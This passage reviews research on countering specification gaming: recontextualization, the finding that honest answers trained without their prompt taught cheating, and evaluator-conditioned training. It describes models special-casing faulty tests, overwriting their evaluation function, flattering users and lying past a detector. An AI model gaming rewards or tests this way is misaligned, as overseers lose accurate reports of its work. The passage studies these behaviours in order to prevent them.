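Unlike inoculation prompting, recontextualization creates a mismatch between prompt and output. The prompt used for training allows or even requests a fault that the model was trying to avoid when it wrote the output. Azarbal and colleagues (2026), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, use this mismatch against specification gaming, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule. The method has five steps:

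1. Identify a fault that the reward might reinforce by mistake, such as code written only to pass the visible tests.
2. Have the model write answers under a prompt that discourages this fault.
3. Score the answers with the flawed reward, without trying to repair it.
4. Replace the prompt with one that is more tolerant of the fault. It can be neutral or openly encourage it.
5. Train on the scored answers under the new prompt.

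If an answer is honest, the model learns to be honest even when the prompt allows cheating. If the answer cheats despite the strict prompt, the model learns to cheat under a more permissive one. Either way, training does not reward the model for cheating under a prompt that asks it not to.

Azarbal and colleagues tested recontextualization on four kinds of specification gaming. In the first, users said how they would judge the answer, for example by counting keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, a judge model scored them only on the stated measure, and GPT-4.1-mini was trained on the highest-scoring ones. Ordinary training taught it to put the measure ahead of quality. Recontextualization prevented this and reduced gaming below its level before training. A general prompt about overfitting to the measure worked better than one that named the specific trick, so developers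 may not have to predict exactly how a model will game the measure.

The second experiment used short Python problems with three visible tests, the first of which was always wrong. The reward was the number of tests passed, so a program with a special case for the wrong test could earn more than a correct one. Recontextualization kept the model from learning to add special cases. In the third experiment, models could overwrite the function that evaluated their code instead of writing correct code, and the method prevented them from learning this too.

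The fourth concerned sycophancy. In each of three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base wrote answers and was trained on those with the highest scores. The reward counted both quality and flattery. Half of the prompts invited flattery, and the rest were ordinary requests. Recontextualization matched ordinary training on quality and made the model less sycophantic.

### What the mismatch costs

Training a model on outputs that ignore part of the prompt can make it worse at following instructions. In the sycophancy experiment, recontextualized models scored about 2% lower than ordinarily trained ones on IFEval, which tests whether models follow constraints that can be checked exactly. With GPT-4.1-mini, ordinary training improved instruction following, while recontextualization improved it less or slightly reduced it. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not consistently fall.

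Recontextualization also makes it harder to get a model to misbehave by asking. This is an advantage over inoculation prompting, which often produces models that still misbehave when asked. Recontextualized models still cheated most when the test prompt encouraged cheating, but they also improved most over ordinary training in that case. This resistance is a drawback when developers need a model to misbehave, as they sometimes do to find loopholes in a training task.

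In a further experiment, on deception, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and a reward that favored lies missed by a detector. When the detector caught 70% of lies, recontextualization reduced deception and improved the answers on a measure that gave no credit for lying. When it caught 95%, ordinary training already reduced deception and did better than recontextualization. A developer who cannot tell how reliable a reward is therefore risks using recontextualization when ordinary training would work better.

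The result with the weaker detector has another explanation, however. The researchers had corrected for the change of prompt with the ratio

π_new(answer | training prompt) / π_old(answer | generation prompt)

Hindsight instruction Replay and LfH use the same kind of ratio. The ratio often fell outside GRPO's clipping limits, so many answers had no effect on training, and this limit on training alone reduced deception. Random prompts gave comparable results, as did ordinary training with the ratios distorted in the same way. The team now recommends a different ratio. Its supervised fine-tuning experiments do not have this problem because they use no such ratio.

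Inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, which uses the instruction to lie for both generation and training, did not work as well in this experiment. The researchers suggest that the instruction also made the model lie more often during training, which offset the protection.

Recontextualization normally changes every prompt, whatever the answer contains. A version closer to hindsight relabeling would change only the prompts of answers that a monitor flags as cheating. Prompts and outputs would then match more often, which should do less harm to instruction following. But any cheating that the monitor missed would keep its ordinary prompt, so training would teach the model subtler forms of cheating. Changing every prompt does not rely on a monitor to catch the cheating.

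### The gap between instruction and output

A simple formula connects these methods. When a model chooses among several options, it gives each a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning changes the raw score of option y, on average, in proportion to

D(y | x′) − π(y | x′)

where x′ is the instruction in the training example, D is the share of training outputs under x′ that chose y, and π is the model's current probability of choosing y under x′. Training therefore moves the model by the gap between what the outputs show and what the instruction already leads it to do. If the two are equal, the average change is zero.

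Suppose a model cheats on 5% of coding problems under a strict prompt, 20% under a neutral one and 50% under a lenient one. Suppose also that selecting answers with a flawed reward doubles the share that cheat. These invented numbers give the following gaps.

| Method | Cheating in the training data | Training prompt | Model's own rate under that prompt | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
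| Ordinary training | 40% | Neutral | 20% | +20 |
| Recontextualization, strict to neutral | 10% | Neutral | 20% | −10 |
| Recontextualization, strict to lenient | 10% | Lenient | 50% | −40 |
| Fine-tuning on a fixed set of cheating answers | 100% | Neutral | 20% | +80 |
| The same set with inoculation prompting | 100% | Lenient | 50% | +50 |

Inoculation prompting only reduces how strongly training encourages cheating. Recontextualization can make training discourage cheating, even though the flawed reward still favors it, because the outputs contain less cheating than the model would normally produce under the training prompt.

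The same reasoning applies to skills. When the purchasing agent's $52 report is paired with the original under-$50 instruction, much of the gap comes from ignoring the price cap. When the instruction is changed to ask for the cheapest of seven suppliers, a capable agent would write the same report, so the remaining gap mostly comes from things worth learning, such as how to find the prices. Relabeling is useful when it removes the part of the gap caused by the mistake but keeps the part that reflects the skill.

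The evidence for this as a general account is thin. None of these studies measures both terms of the formula before training and compares the difference with the model's later behavior. The closest evidence is the correlation Wichers and colleagues found between how strongly a prompt elicits a fault and how well the prompt protects against that fault. The formula also describes only the training prompt and does not predict how far the change spreads to the prompts people use later. For example, training on the weaker Llama 2 failures under a request for incorrect solutions made the model worse when asked for correct ones.

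### Correct answers that taught cheating

If a strict prompt followed by a lenient one reduces cheating, the opposite order should increase it. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that this can happen even when no answer in the training data cheats.

They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one incorrect test case and a system prompt that told it to pass the tests, even if this required a special case. It cheated 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones and checked them with a judge model. They also searched the data by hand and removed two or three cheating answers that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, which they used in two ways:

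| Training prompt | Outputs | Cheating on new problems of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| With the request to pass the tests at any cost | 146 honest answers | Less than before training |
| Without that request | The same 146 honest answers | More than before training |

The comparison is unusually clean because the outputs are identical and only the instruction differs. Applied to the final answers alone, the formula predicts less cheating in the second row too, since none of the answers cheats. But each output also contains written reasoning. In the training data, 50% of the reasoning mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one example, a test listed 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning included the option of adding a special case to get around the error, but the function it then wrote was correct.

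When the prompt includes the request, thoughts about passing faulty tests are a natural response to it. Without the request, the model learns to think about passing such tests when nobody has mentioned them, which can lead it to cheat on other problems. The gap for the answers may therefore discourage cheating while the gap for the reasoning encourages it.

Results with other models fit this explanation. Training on the same 146 examples without the request increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Those two models often cheated before training, so honest answers were a larger change for them. In every model, removing the request led to more cheating than keeping it. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's outputs through patterns unrelated to their meaning, usually works only between closely related models. It is therefore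 unlikely to be the whole cause, since the effect also appeared in models other than GPT-4o-mini.

Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest answers without the request to pass the tests at any cost produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on answers that all cheated. This is less alarming than it sounds because the ordinary training kept the request, so it was a form of inoculation prompting and probably limited what the model learned from the cheating answers.

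The most informative missing experiment is training on the final code without the reasoning. If cheating no longer increased, the reasoning would be the cause. The researchers agree that this test would be valuable. They observed the effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they do not think it explains why leading models cheat today. But the effect does mean that even a perfect check of final answers may not be enough if training omits the prompt that produced them.

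This is a reason to take leftover reasoning seriously in hindsight relabeling. If the original instruction encouraged something harmful, the model may learn from that reasoning to consider it unprompted, even though the new instruction fits the result perfectly.

### Telling the model who is judging

A training prompt can also describe the flaw in the reward instead of asking for the faulty behavior. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any the model has encountered. Each output matches the evaluator described in its example, so the model may learn how its behavior should vary with the evaluator and extend that pattern to the better one.

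The first experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on political texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Every text was biased and labeled with its bias. At test time the label was "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the model treated opposing sides of an issue equally.

| Training | Even-handed responses | Refusals |
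|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Biased texts without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Biased texts with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Biased texts with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

The shuffled labels had the same wording and format as the correct ones but did not help, so the benefit depended on each label matching its text. Training on biased texts lowered the model's even-handedness by 32 points, and correct labels prevented only 15 points of that loss, so a developer who could avoid the biased data altogether would do better.

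Wang and colleagues could use random strings as labels because their test label had appeared in thousands of training examples. Here the test label had appeared in none, so the model had to rely on what the word "unbiased" already meant.

The second experiment used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The reward depended on a suggestibility score s, which describes how much the evaluator likes agreement:

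| | The model accepts the answer | The model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right | The larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| The user is wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If its values are spread evenly, accepting a wrong answer scores 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so checking the sum doesn't raise the average score of a model that isn't given s. With a label that gives s, the model can learn to reject wrong answers when s is below 1 and accept them when s is above 1. The test used a label of zero, which is outside the training range.

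With correct labels, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. Its accuracy was 73.8% with correct labels, 51.5% without labels and 48.4% with shuffled ones. These figures are averages, and the results differed sharply between training runs. The model learned to follow the label in six of nine runs and remained sycophantic in the other three.

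Harris and colleagues describe their studies as intentionally small. In the political experiment, a model from the same family as the one that wrote the training texts judged the results, which may have favored the trained models. Both experiments used single replies instead of long tasks, and neither compared the method with inoculation prompting. The arithmetic experiment was also relatively easy to generalize from, because honesty already earned a higher reward than agreement in about half of its training cases. A developer whose reward always favors the fault would have no such cases.
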